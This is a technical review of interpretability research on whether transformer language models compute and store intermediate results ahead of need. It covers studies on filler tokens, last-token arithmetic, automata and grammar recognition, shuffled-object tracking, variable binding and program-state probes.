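A hint about the topic can also help the model prepare. When the task was to find a person of a given nationality, copying the query worked in 50% of cases, and in 63% when the prompt began with "Recall the nationality of these people:". Although the hint doesn't specify which nationality to find, it may lead the model to represent nationality at each name, where the filter heads can use it later.

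The flag is a good candidate for pre-caching. After "apple" in our list, the next token is a comma whether or not apples match the question, so the flag hardly helps to predict it. But circuit sharing could also produce the flag. The general meaning "fruit" may well be a breadcrumb, because it helps to predict the next item in many ordinary lists.

### Dependencies in school math problems

The same math problem can end with many different questions, and each may need different calculations. Suppose a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ends with the question "What is Y?" The shortest solution includes X and Y but not E. Until the question appears, the model has no information showing that E is irrelevant.

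In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial problems of this kind, written as sentences about things like classrooms and backpacks. All calculations were modulo 23, to keep the arithmetic simple. The models solved 99% of new problems similar to the training data, and their solutions almost never contained an unnecessary step.

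The team tested whether the models had already worked out which quantities depend on which. They cut the text off just before the question, added a description of two quantities, and trained a probe to read from the last added token whether one depends on the other. Even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant to the question, the probe's accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.7% across the tests. Probes on an untrained transformer did much worse, so the probe could not have learned the task by itself.

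Ye and colleagues conclude that the model computes all the dependencies before anyone asks a question. But their probing method adds the names of the two quantities to the input before reading out the answer, which is itself a kind of question. The added tokens pass through every layer and can attend to the whole problem, so the model could work out the dependency at those tokens, on demand. The comparison with an untrained model doesn't rule this out, because an untrained model can't do the calculation at any token.

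This concern is more serious because the probes scored almost as well on models the team trained on problems that begin with the question. These models don't need to work out dependencies for irrelevant quantities. Either they prepare this information anyway, or they work it out when the probe names the quantities. A stricter test would let the added tokens read the problem only in the upper layers. If accuracy stayed high, the models must have done at least part of the work earlier.

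Ye and colleagues also describe working out the dependencies as a skill beyond what the training data requires. The final solutions don't require it, because they contain only necessary steps. But if the question comes last, working out dependencies early could make the solution easier to predict, whatever the question is. Training to reduce errors in predicting the solution could therefore teach the model to do this, which would be ordinary pre-caching.

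There is better evidence that models prepare after reading the question and before writing the solution. Probes at that point identified which quantities the solution would need with 95% to 99.8% accuracy on problems with the question last. In harder cases, made by replacing the original question with a new one, the models sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need. The probes classified only 17% to 49% of those quantities correctly, so they usually labeled them as necessary before the model went on to calculate them.

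This agreement suggests that the probe detects something related to the model's choices, but the team did not test whether changing the hidden states would change the solution. The information is also useful immediately, because to write even the first step, the model has to pick a quantity that the answer depends on, which may require tracing the whole chain back from the question.

### Mental arithmetic at the last token

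Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that Llama 3 8B can correctly answer a sum such as 42 + 20 − 15 even if all the calculation takes place at the last token. The model could calculate 62 as soon as it has read 20, but it does not need to.

They established this by restricting the model in three stages:

1. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, no token receives information about the other numbers. The team replaced each token's state with its average over many problems that have the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. The state at 20 can therefore represent the number 20 and the form of the problem, but nothing about 42.
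2. In the next two layers, the last token can attend to all the others. The other tokens can attend only to themselves and to a marker at the start of the text.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token has the same restriction as the others and has to finish the calculation with what it has already collected.

No earlier column can hold the partial result 62 under these rules, because none receives both 42 and 20. The next table shows how often the ordinary model was right, and how often the restricted model was right on the problems the ordinary one solved. The numbers A, B and C ranged from 0 to 100.

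| Prompt | Ordinary model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Addition in a story about cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Addition in a Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The restriction barely reduces performance on sums of three numbers. This shows that early partial sums are unnecessary, but the ordinary model may still compute them. Mamidanna and colleagues provide some evidence that the restricted and ordinary models work the same way. In both, the correct answer started to appear among the top candidates at around layer 24. Blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in only the first of the two transfer layers also greatly reduced the ordinary model's performance on every type of calculation they tested.

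*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also reports that attention moves information about numbers to the last token mainly at a few layers. It suggests that the model may need to attend explicitly to only one of the two numbers, so there may be more than one way to complete the calculation.

The failures on the cookie story and the Python program are harder to interpret. In the program, `a` and `b` receive their values before `print(a + b)`, so earlier columns may need to record which number belongs to which variable. The restriction prevents this. But the team chose the two transfer layers to suit plain sums, and the ordinary model may transfer the numbers at other layers in these prompts. The team tested models whose tokenizers treat each of these numbers as a single token. Models that split a number into several tokens have to combine its digits somewhere, and the team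 left those models for future work.

Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that the calculation happens late because training requires a model to predict the next token at every position, which may leave no capacity for intermediate results. This can't be a general rule, since pre-caching greatly improved the multiplication models of Wu and colleagues. Perhaps short sums are easy enough for Llama to finish in its remaining layers.

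### Reading hidden calculations from filler tokens

The Redwood Research experiment showed that filler tokens can improve a model's accuracy, but not what the model computes at those tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They placed dots, counting numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer, and required the models to answer without written reasoning.

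| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% to 72% | not stated |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| A letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| System of equations | Value of a variable defined through another | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

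The same filler gave no benefit when it came before the question, so a longer prompt is not enough to help. The models also did worse with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones.

The team applied the unembedding at every layer to read the hidden states at the filler tokens. In the tungsten question, we would look for 74, then 6, then their sum, 80. Across many questions of this type, the first atomic number was clearest at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had usually retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

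The team also tried to decode the values without knowing them beforehand. They added up the evidence for each token across layers and filler positions, after subtracting what was common to all questions. In the equations task, the target value was among the top two numbers decoded from DeepSeek in 82% of the questions it answered correctly. In the task with two facts, both atomic numbers ranked highest in only 35%. Claude Sonnet, another language model, identified both in 82% when it interpreted the top 50 tokens, but in only 36% when it was given just the numbers. It apparently used other decoded tokens, such as the names of elements, to choose between candidates.

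To test whether the models use these values, the team replaced the key-value cache at the filler tokens with the cache from another question. Mozart died at 35, so the answer to the first example is 35 + 93 = 128. If the replacement cache comes from a question that adds 93 to the age of someone who died at 42, a model that relies on the filler should move towards 135. With 100 filler dots, the other question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11 among DeepSeek's candidate tokens, and DeepSeek gave that answer in 13% of cases.

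The intervention also worked in the equations task, where the model has to calculate the missing value from numbers in the prompt. The other answer rose from rank 236 to 15, but became the output in only 6% of cases. The filler content clearly influences the answer, but the model does not depend on it completely, and the last token can still attend to the question directly.

A more precise version of the test used two facts and 50 dots. Replacing the cache at all 53 filler positions (the dots and a few other tokens) improved the rank of the other answer by 70 places. Replacing it at only the 12 positions where the team could read the first atomic number improved the rank by 65 places, and replacing it at the other 41 improved the rank by 12. The model therefore uses that number mostly from the 12 positions where it was readable.

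This is good evidence of storage and later use. The models had no special training to use filler, so they may have learned these computations on ordinary text and applied them to the dots. The decoding method works best for values that correspond to a single token, such as a number or the name of an element, so it could miss results in other forms.

### When waiting costs little

The experiments with lists and filler show that what a model can compute in advance depends on the order of the text. A model can't mark an apple as the right answer before the text indicates that the question is about fruit, and it can't use filler to work on a question that comes after the filler.

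If the question comes last, the number of possible questions also matters. Sen Sharma and colleagues use objects from 16 categories, so a model would need 80 flags to cover every category for a list of five items, but only five flags if it already knew the category. Storing each item's general meaning is much more efficient and leaves only one comparison for later. The information at a name in Geva and colleagues' experiment is similar, because the same associations can be used to answer questions about an owner, a founder or a city.

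This doesn't explain why Llama can leave a sum until the end, because in A + B + C the partial sum A + B is useful whatever C is. But Llama has 15 layers left after it collects the numbers, which are evidently enough to compute the whole sum, so starting earlier would gain little.

On other tasks, models do run out of layers. Brauer and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues on questions that combine two facts. The model finds the first fact in early layers and needs it to look up the second in later ones. Copying a hidden state from a late layer back to an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to finish, corrected up to 66% of the answers it had got wrong.

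Filler can't solve this problem directly. Each layer can use only results from lower layers, so no path from the question to the answer can contain more sequential steps than the model has layers, however many dots lie between them. The dots do provide more room for parallel work. In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same layer order as when DeepSeek answered without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Writing a result as a token lets the model start again from the bottom layer with that result as input, which it can't do with a value held only in the cache.

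## What must a transformer store to carry out a formal procedure?

Rofin and colleagues suggest that many code features in Gemma 2 have delayed effects because the model has to imitate a formal device, such as a parser. For `print(a + b)`, a parser builds a syntax tree with the function call at the top, the sum below it and the two variables at the bottom. Rofin and colleagues don't test this explanation, which would require finding parts of such a tree in Gemma 2 and showing that later predictions depend on them.

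The explanation depends on their argument that a myopic model can't learn a two-step attention procedure like the one in Conditioned Majority, where the stored result never helps predict the next token. They expect this limit to affect many procedures with more than one attention step, such as those that Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) describe in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Whether the argument applies to a particular procedure depends on what the procedure stores and which columns use the stored result.

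### Automata, counters, stacks and grammars

Suppose we want to check that every bracket in this string closes in the right order:

`( [ ] [ ( ) ] )`

Formal devices differ in how much they can store while reading their input. A finite automaton is in one of a fixed number of states at each step. A rule δ gives the new state from the previous state and the current symbol: *q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ). If we ignore the kinds of bracket and allow at most three levels of nesting, five states are enough to check whether brackets are balanced. There is one state for each depth from 0 to 3, and one for errors. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise.

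A counter holds a number with no upper limit, so it can track any depth. With one counter for round brackets and another for square ones, a device would accept our string, but it would also accept `([)]`, where the brackets cross. To reject `([)]`, it needs a stack, a list in which it can add or remove items only at the top. It adds each opening bracket to the stack, and at each closing bracket it removes the top item and checks that the two brackets are the same kind.

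| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack | `(` | `([` | `(` | `([` | `([(` | `([` | `(` | empty |

A context-free grammar describes the same strings by how they are built. We start with the symbol S and keep replacing each S with `(S)`, `[S]`, SS or nothing. These replacements form a tree, with the outer round brackets at the top and the two square pairs below them. Parsing means recovering the tree from the string. A parser can do this for brackets in one pass with a stack. In other grammars, the same stretch of text can be grouped in several ways, and the parser has to keep the alternatives until the rest of the text rules some out.

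### Combining segments in parallel

Reading our string from left to right takes eight steps, because each depth depends on the one before it. A transformer that used one layer per step would need as many layers as there are tokens. A transformer can use fewer layers by summarising short segments separately and then combining the summaries.

If we again ignore the kinds of bracket, we can summarise any segment by the number of its unmatched closing brackets and the number of its unmatched opening brackets. When we join two segments, each unmatched opening bracket on the left cancels one unmatched closing bracket on the right, until one side runs out.

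| Round | Summaries (unmatched closing, unmatched opening) |
|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) for each opening bracket, (1, 0) for each closing bracket |
| 1 | Tokens 1–2: (0, 2). Tokens 3–4: (1, 1). Tokens 5–6: (0, 0). Tokens 7–8: (2, 0) |
| 2 | Tokens 1–4: (0, 2). Tokens 5–8: (2, 0) |
| 3 | Tokens 1–8: (0, 0), so the string is balanced |

Each round doubles the length of the segments. Eight tokens therefore take three rounds instead of eight steps, and 1,024 tokens take ten rounds.

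The same method works for any finite automaton. The summary of a segment is a table that maps each state the automaton could be in before the segment to its state afterwards. To combine two tables, we look up each result of the first in the second. For an automaton with five states, the table has five entries however long the segment is.

A language model may need the depth at every token, not only the last. It can get this if each token reads a summary from one token back in the first round, two tokens back in the second and four tokens back in the third. After the first round, token 4 has a summary of tokens 3–4, which token 6 reads in the second round. After the second round, token 4 has a summary of tokens 1–4, which token 8 reads in the third.

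The model therefore stores intermediate results at token 4 for later tokens, but its prediction at token 4 also depends on them. The summary of tokens 3–4 is a step towards computing the depth at token 4, which affects whether a closing bracket can come next. Even a myopic model would benefit from computing this summary, so it could be a breadcrumb. Showing that a procedure needs two attention steps is therefore not enough to show that it requires pre-caching.

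### Shortcuts through an automaton

Liu and colleagues asked how many layers a transformer needs to output the state of an automaton after every symbol of an input of length *T*. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than *T*. Their main results depend on the kind of automaton:

| Automaton | Number of layers |
|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Enough if it grows with log *T* |
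| Any solvable automaton | A fixed number is enough, whatever *T* is |
| Movement along a line with two ends | Two are enough, with one non-standard operation |
| Any non-solvable automaton | No fixed number is enough, unless two classes of circuits thought to be different are the same |

The first result comes from combining segments as described above. For an automaton with |*Q*| states, the width of the attention layers grows in proportion to |*Q*|, and the width of the feedforward layers grows in proportion to |*Q*|².

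The second result uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to break an automaton into simpler ones. For a solvable automaton, these are counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that keep the last value written to them. One layer can simulate either kind. For example, to check whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, a head can attend equally to all the symbols, which gives the share of ones. The feedforward part then converts this share into "even" or "odd", so the model doesn't need to read the answer for the previous token.

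In the second result, the number of layers scales roughly as |*Q*|² log |*Q*|, where |*Q*| is the number of states, and the layers may have to be extremely wide. The result therefore doesn't show that a practical model can simulate every solvable automaton.

One example of a non-solvable automaton is a row of five different cups with instructions that can rearrange them in any way. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough to determine the final arrangement. The lower bound applies to models whose width grows at most polynomially with *T* and whose numbers have a precision of about log *T* bits. It assumes that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is widely believed but unproven. TC⁰ consists of circuits with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomial width. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews the proofs that transformers with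 limited precision and a fixed number of layers can do no more than such circuits.

These theorems show which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Liu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of 100 symbols. For every finite automaton they tested, including the one that rearranges five items, at least one model reached more than 99% accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. More complex automata generally needed more layers. Training was unstable and the team usually reported the best of 20 runs, so a typical run may do much worse.

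Since the models have far fewer layers than the inputs have symbols, they can't be updating the state one symbol per layer. Some attention heads also resembled parts of the proofs. On the task with movement along a line, for example, heads attended to the last time the position had reached either end. But the team doesn't claim that the trained models implement the theorems' constructions, and attention patterns alone don't show that they do.

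The training in these experiments also gave the model the correct state at every token. This directly rewarded each column for computing the state, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a model trained on ordinary text would learn to prepare it. When training revealed the state at only some tokens, the transformers sometimes failed to learn a good solution to the five-item task. An LSTM, a network that updates one internal state token by token, remained accurate. Ordinary text is closer to this harder case, because the next token often reveals little about the state.

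### Unfamiliar counts and longer inputs

A shortcut can be correct on familiar inputs and fail on others that follow the same rules. In the even-or-odd task, a random string of 100 zeros and ones almost always contains between 35 and 65 ones. A model that counts the ones and converts the count into "even" or "odd" is therefore almost never trained on a count of 90. An automaton avoids this problem because it only switches between two states.

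Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their trained models. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and the errors occurred at counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer inputs, both on this task and on nested brackets. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but did not fix the problem.

Having the model write down the state after every symbol and making its attention favour recent tokens avoided both failures. The text then holds the state, so the model needs no hidden intermediate results and only has to read the last state it wrote and update it once. In tests, this gave perfect accuracy on unfamiliar counts and longer inputs, but the model had to generate a token for each step.

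Another solution is to change the architecture. In *STACKTRANS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed trainable stacks between a transformer's layers. At each token, the model adds an item to a stack, removes one or leaves the stack as it is.

| Task | Standard transformer | Transformer with stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number of ones | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Carrying out stack operations | 0.53 | 0.92 |
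| Reversing a string | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Binary multiplication | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The standard model's score of 0.50 on the first task seems to contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose transformers learned it. The difference is probably due to input length, since Zhang and colleagues note that transformers can do well on inputs of the same length as those in training and still fail on longer or shorter ones. The comparison suggests that an ordinary transformer doesn't easily learn a stack procedure that works at any length, but it doesn't show what such a model stores at the lengths it can handle.

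### How far a fixed number of layers can go

Real models have a fixed number of layers, but they also have a maximum input length, so the theoretical limits may not matter in practice. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how the number of layers relates to the input length. They also criticised Liu and colleagues' first theorem because it may need different weights for each input length and simplifies the architecture. Their own construction uses the same weights for all lengths and repeats a block of layers about log₂ *n* times for an input of *n* tokens.

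If we write out the repeated blocks as ordinary layers, we get a standard transformer that works for inputs up to some maximum length. Reportedly, 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language for strings of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers are enough for up to 440,000.

These numbers correspond to four layers for each doubling of the length, plus five. But the theorem in the same paper describes a block of eight layers repeated for each doubling, followed by nine more. By that count, 32 layers would cover only about 7 tokens and 80 layers about 470. The maximum length grows exponentially with the number of layers under both counts, but the exact figures are uncertain. A trained model could also exceed them if it had a more efficient solution for a particular language.

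Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on difficult regular languages and found that the number of layers needed grew with the logarithm of the input length. Adding layers was much more effective than making them wider. According to their theory, a model with a fixed number of layers would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

Grammars can require more storage as well as more layers. A standard parser fills in a table showing which grammar symbols could have produced each segment of the text. A text of 300 tokens has 45,150 segments, but a transformer has only 300 columns in which to store these results.

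*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers can recognize every context-free language with a number of layers proportional to log *n* if the input also contains padding tokens, which provide extra columns. General grammars may need a great deal of padding, but unambiguous grammars, in which every string has only one tree, need less. In the paper's experiments, repeated layers and padding helped only modestly on some of the languages tested. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) argues that extra tokens can also help when the number of layers is fixed.

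All these results concern what some choice of weights could compute. To find out what models learn to store, researchers have trained small models on artificial languages and looked at their hidden states.

### Counters in a one-layer model

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer models on four bracket languages. The first has a single kind of bracket. The others mix two, four or six kinds, and each kind must balance separately, so `([)]` is allowed. Counters are enough for these languages, although the paper refers to stacks, because the order of different kinds of bracket doesn't matter.

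At each token, the model had to predict which symbols could come next. The team then trained probes to read the depth of each kind of bracket from the output of the model's only layer. Even linear probes were accurate, while probes trained on randomly assigned depths did little better than guessing. Accuracy was highest for the language with six kinds of bracket, perhaps because the depth of each kind changes only about once every six tokens.

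Tiwari and colleagues showed only that the depths can be read from the model. They explicitly do not claim that the model uses them, and they leave tests of this to future work.

The probed depths also can't be preparation in our sense. The model has no second attention layer, so later tokens can't use what the first layer computed at earlier ones. The model has to count the brackets from the beginning of the text again at each token. The exact depth may be a by-product of this count. To predict which symbols are allowed, the model only needs to compute whether a bracket is open, and one is open at both depth 3 and depth 4. A formal state can therefore appear at every token even if the model never passes it from one token to the next.

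### Grammar symbols at the ends of segments

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied models that can pass results between tokens. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models to predict the next token in strings from artificial grammars. The grammars' parse trees had seven levels, and each rule replaced a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below. The strings were typically 200 to 350 tokens long. The hardest grammars had only three symbols at each level below the top, which made short stretches of text highly ambiguous.

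The team compared the models with dynamic programming, a method that solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. For a grammar, a small problem is whether symbol *a* can produce tokens *i* + 1 to *j*. If one symbol can produce tokens *k* + 1 to *i*, another can produce tokens *i* + 1 to *j*, and a rule expands a third symbol into those two in that order, then the third symbol can produce tokens *k* + 1 to *j*. To do this step at token *j*, a transformer has to read what it stored at token *i*, the end of the previous segment.

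They found evidence for both the storage and the reading:

- Linear probes could recover the grammar symbol above a segment almost perfectly from the hidden state at the segment's last token or its immediate neighbours.
- After the team subtracted the average attention for each distance, tokens at the end of a segment still attended strongly to the nearest ends of earlier segments.

The model never saw these symbols in training, so it must have worked them out from the strings. Allen-Zhu and Li consider the two findings strong evidence that the models largely imitate dynamic programming.

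However, another of their experiments makes the attention pattern harder to interpret. They trained a model whose attention depends only on the distance between tokens. Its attention weights are the same for every text, so it can't search for the end of a segment. The table shows results for the hardest grammar. The probes used all the columns together to predict the symbols above each token at five levels of the tree.

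| Model | Probe accuracy across the five levels | KL divergence from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Attention depends on text and distance | 93% to 100% | 0.00043 |
| Attention depends only on distance | 94% to 100% | 0.00093 |
| Original GPT-2 position method | 86% to 100% | 0.00455 |
| Untrained | 45% to 71% | not stated |

The model with fixed attention represented the grammar symbols as clearly as the best model, and it predicted better than the original GPT-2 design. Attention to the ends of segments seems to improve predictions, but a model can represent most of the tree without it.

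The evidence consists of probes and attention statistics, which show that the symbols can be read out but not that the model uses them. One could test whether it does by replacing the stored symbol at the end of a segment and checking whether later tokens follow the rules for the new symbol.

The symbols may not be pre-cached, even if later tokens use them. When a segment ends, the symbol above it restricts what can come next, so a model could learn to represent that symbol from next-token errors alone and then reuse it in larger segments.

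### A model trained only on the last token

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses a training task that rules out this explanation. The model reads a string from an artificial grammar and predicts only its last token. The earlier columns don't have to predict anything, so direct learning can't produce any features in them.

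The grammar has three layers of rules and eight symbols at each level, and each rule produces two or three symbols. The longest strings have 27 tokens, arranged in three groups of three groups of three. The model has to predict token 27 from the first 26.

The first difficulty is that the last three tokens could form one group, or the last two could form a pair that follows a separate group. If the group is known to have three tokens, predicting from the two visible ones leaves an average loss of about 0.69. Uncertainty about the grouping adds about 0.52. The model can remove this uncertainty by detecting that tokens 22 to 24 already form a complete group.

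As training continued, the loss fell in stages. At each stage, a linear probe could read a new grammar symbol at the last token of the segment it covers:

| Segment | Where the probe read its symbol | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 22–24 | Token 24 | Tells the model that the last three tokens form a group |
| Tokens 19–21 | Token 21 | Lets it use the rules that combine groups of tokens |
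| Tokens 1–9 | Token 9 | Lets it use the rules at the top of the tree |

These symbols are much better candidates for pre-caching than those in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. The entire training signal came from the last prediction, so anything the model learned to compute at token 9 must have been learned because it helped with that prediction. Circuit sharing may have spread the computation from one early column to another, but no early column was trained to predict its own next token, so the computation could not have originated that way. Myopic training would give these early columns no training signal.

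In models with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol for tokens 1 to 9 became readable around the middle layer. The prediction at the last token then gradually improved over the remaining layers. This order leaves the last token enough layers to read and use the stored symbol.

The number of layers needed also depended on whether the model had to work out the grouping. When every string had the same tree shape, a three-layer model learned the task, using one more level of the grammar at each layer. When the shapes varied, three-layer models never reached the best possible loss, even when Parley made them much wider and trained them for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six layers improved training and made it more stable, and twelve brought no further gain.

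Parley compares this computation to the inside–outside algorithm, which first works out which symbols could have produced each segment and then uses the surrounding text to rule some out. The comparison is based on probes and the timing of the stages. Parley didn't alter the stored symbols, so we don't know whether the last token relies on the ones the probes found. One could test this by replacing the symbol at token 9 and checking whether the prediction for token 27 changes as the grammar requires.

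## Do trained language models carry out formal procedures on code and sequences?

Liu and colleagues trained transformers that output the correct states of an automaton, but did not establish how the models computed them. Later studies examined the internal workings of models that reorder objects, follow variables through a program, write small programs or decide where to end a line. If these models carry out formal procedures, their intermediate results should affect the output, and the procedures should also work on inputs unlike those in training.

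### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Each rearrangement was one token, and the model had to give the objects' current order after each one. Most experiments started from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model pretrained on ordinary text.

Three digits can describe a rearrangement of three objects in the order ABC. The digits give the new places of the first, second and third objects, in that order. For example, 312 moves the first object to third place, the second to first and the third to second.

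| Step | Rearrangement | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | BAC |
| 2 | 132 | BCA |
| 3 | 312 | CAB |
| 4 | 213 | ACB |

Working from left to right takes four steps, but we can also do it in two rounds. In the first round, we combine 213 and 132 into 312, and separately combine 312 and 213 into 321. In the second, we apply 312 and then 321 to ABC, which gives BCA and then ACB.

We can also rule out half of the possible orders by counting. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even, a property called its parity. 213 and 132 are odd because each takes one swap, while 312 is even because it takes two. The sequence contains three odd rearrangements, so the result must be odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA.

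Li and colleagues worked out what probes should find in the hidden states under four possible procedures:

| Procedure | Share of states a probe can read | When parity becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One rearrangement per layer | Grows steadily with each layer | Together with the state, if at all |
| Everything at once | Reaches 100% after a fixed number of layers | After a fixed number of layers |
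| Combine segments | Doubles with each layer | Together with the state, if at all |
| Parity first, then combine segments | Doubles with each layer | Early, for the whole sequence |

The researchers also used activation patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original hidden states at one layer for a stretch of tokens from the start. If this brought back the original final answer, the model was still using information from that stretch at that layer. When a model combines segments, this information travels twice as far with each layer, so the stretch has to be much longer in deeper layers to restore the answer. In a model that computes parity first, there should also be a middle region where restoring the states recovers everything about the answer except its parity.

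All the models the team examined in detail fitted one of the last two procedures. The team found no evidence that any model applied one rearrangement per layer or all of them at once. The parity-first models, unlike those that only combined segments, had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd rearrangements, which a model needs in order to count them.

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which procedure a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between combining segments and computing parity first. Pythia models usually combined segments if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and usually computed parity first if they had not. Training a model to predict parity beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity-first procedure.

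The hidden states seem to contain intermediate results that later tokens use, but it isn't clear that the model pre-caches them. The model was trained to give the order after every token, so each column also needed such results for its own answer. The patching shows that the answer depends on particular tokens at particular layers. But it replaces whole hidden states, so it doesn't show that those states contain the combined rearrangement, and Li and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient. A stricter test would insert the result for a different segment and check whether the answer changes to match.

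The models were almost perfect up to about their training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. Models that only combined segments were generally more accurate on longer sequences. In one experiment that increased the training length in stages, these models could process sequences of 50 tokens after training on 25, while parity-first models could not. Parity-first models still gave orderings with the right parity at lengths where the orderings themselves were wrong.

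Tracking five objects as they are shuffled is among the hardest state-tracking tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts these tasks by the updates they allow. The most general class allows any update to a finite state, while a much more limited class covers values that never change once written. Looking up a variable belongs to the limited class if the program never reassigns its variables.

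### Following a variable to its value

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on short programs. Here is a shortened example:

`b = 8`
`q = b`
`z = q`
`#z:`

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, which is 8. The actual programs had 16 assignments before the query, including chains of up to four links and assignments irrelevant to the answer. The model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

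To trace the value, the researchers changed the `8` to another digit and ran the model on both the original and the changed program. They then copied hidden states from the changed run into the original run, one place at a time, to see which states made the model answer with the new digit. In the middle and upper layers, the value moved from the `8` to the `b` on the second line, then to the `q` on the third line, and finally to the question. The researchers also found ten directions that represent the digit and 26 that represent the variable's name. Swapping only these directions had the intended effect in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for names.

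This is one of the clearest cases of a model storing an intermediate result before it needs it. The token after the `b` on the second line is always a line break, so the value of `q` can't help predict it. The text up to that point also doesn't show whether a later question will be about `q`, which equals 8. Direct learning therefore can't explain why the model stores the value there, which leaves pre-caching and circuit sharing. Circuit sharing is possible because the model could use the same weights to look up the variable in the question. Training a myopic model on these programs would show how much the stored values depend on later errors.

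The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. With four links, copying the state at a single place stopped having an effect after the second link, even though the model still answered correctly. Perhaps the value takes several routes at once in these programs, so changing one is not enough.

The model also uses a shortcut it learned early in training. Long chains tend to start near the top of the program, so the number on the first line is often the answer. Accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% when the model learned to answer with numbers from the first two lines. Much later, it learned to follow the chain. The finished model still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line, and its earliest layers move the number straight to the last token. The model follows the chain when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

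All the programs in the main experiments had 17 lines and at most four links, so the results don't show whether the procedure works on longer ones. The researchers also review evidence that models trained on ordinary text link names to values. Earlier studies found, for example, that the larger Pythia and LLaMA models attach matching vectors to an entity and its attribute, and that moving these vectors changes which attribute the model assigns to each entity.

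### Predicting program states before writing the program

The variable model answers questions about a finished program. In an older study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for program states in a model that writes the program itself. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The prompt shows five starting grids and the grid that the program should produce from each. The model then has to write the program from five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down.

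Researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. The training text never showed the grid the programs acted on partway through a run. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new prompts were correct.

The researchers trained probes on the hidden states to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The table gives the geometric mean of the three accuracies. The first column of scores is for the state after the command the model is about to write. The last row shows the accuracy of taking the true state after that command and assuming it stays the same afterward.

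| Method | After the next command | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Assume nothing changes | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

Only the largest probe beats this assumption, and only by 1.7 points at the longest distance. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because they have to extract the first state from the model, whereas the last row starts from the correct state. Jin and Rinard also note that the probes lose accuracy more slowly with distance, and they conclude that the model encodes what it intends to write. But the prompt already shows where the robot must end up, so a probe could partly predict its path from that alone.

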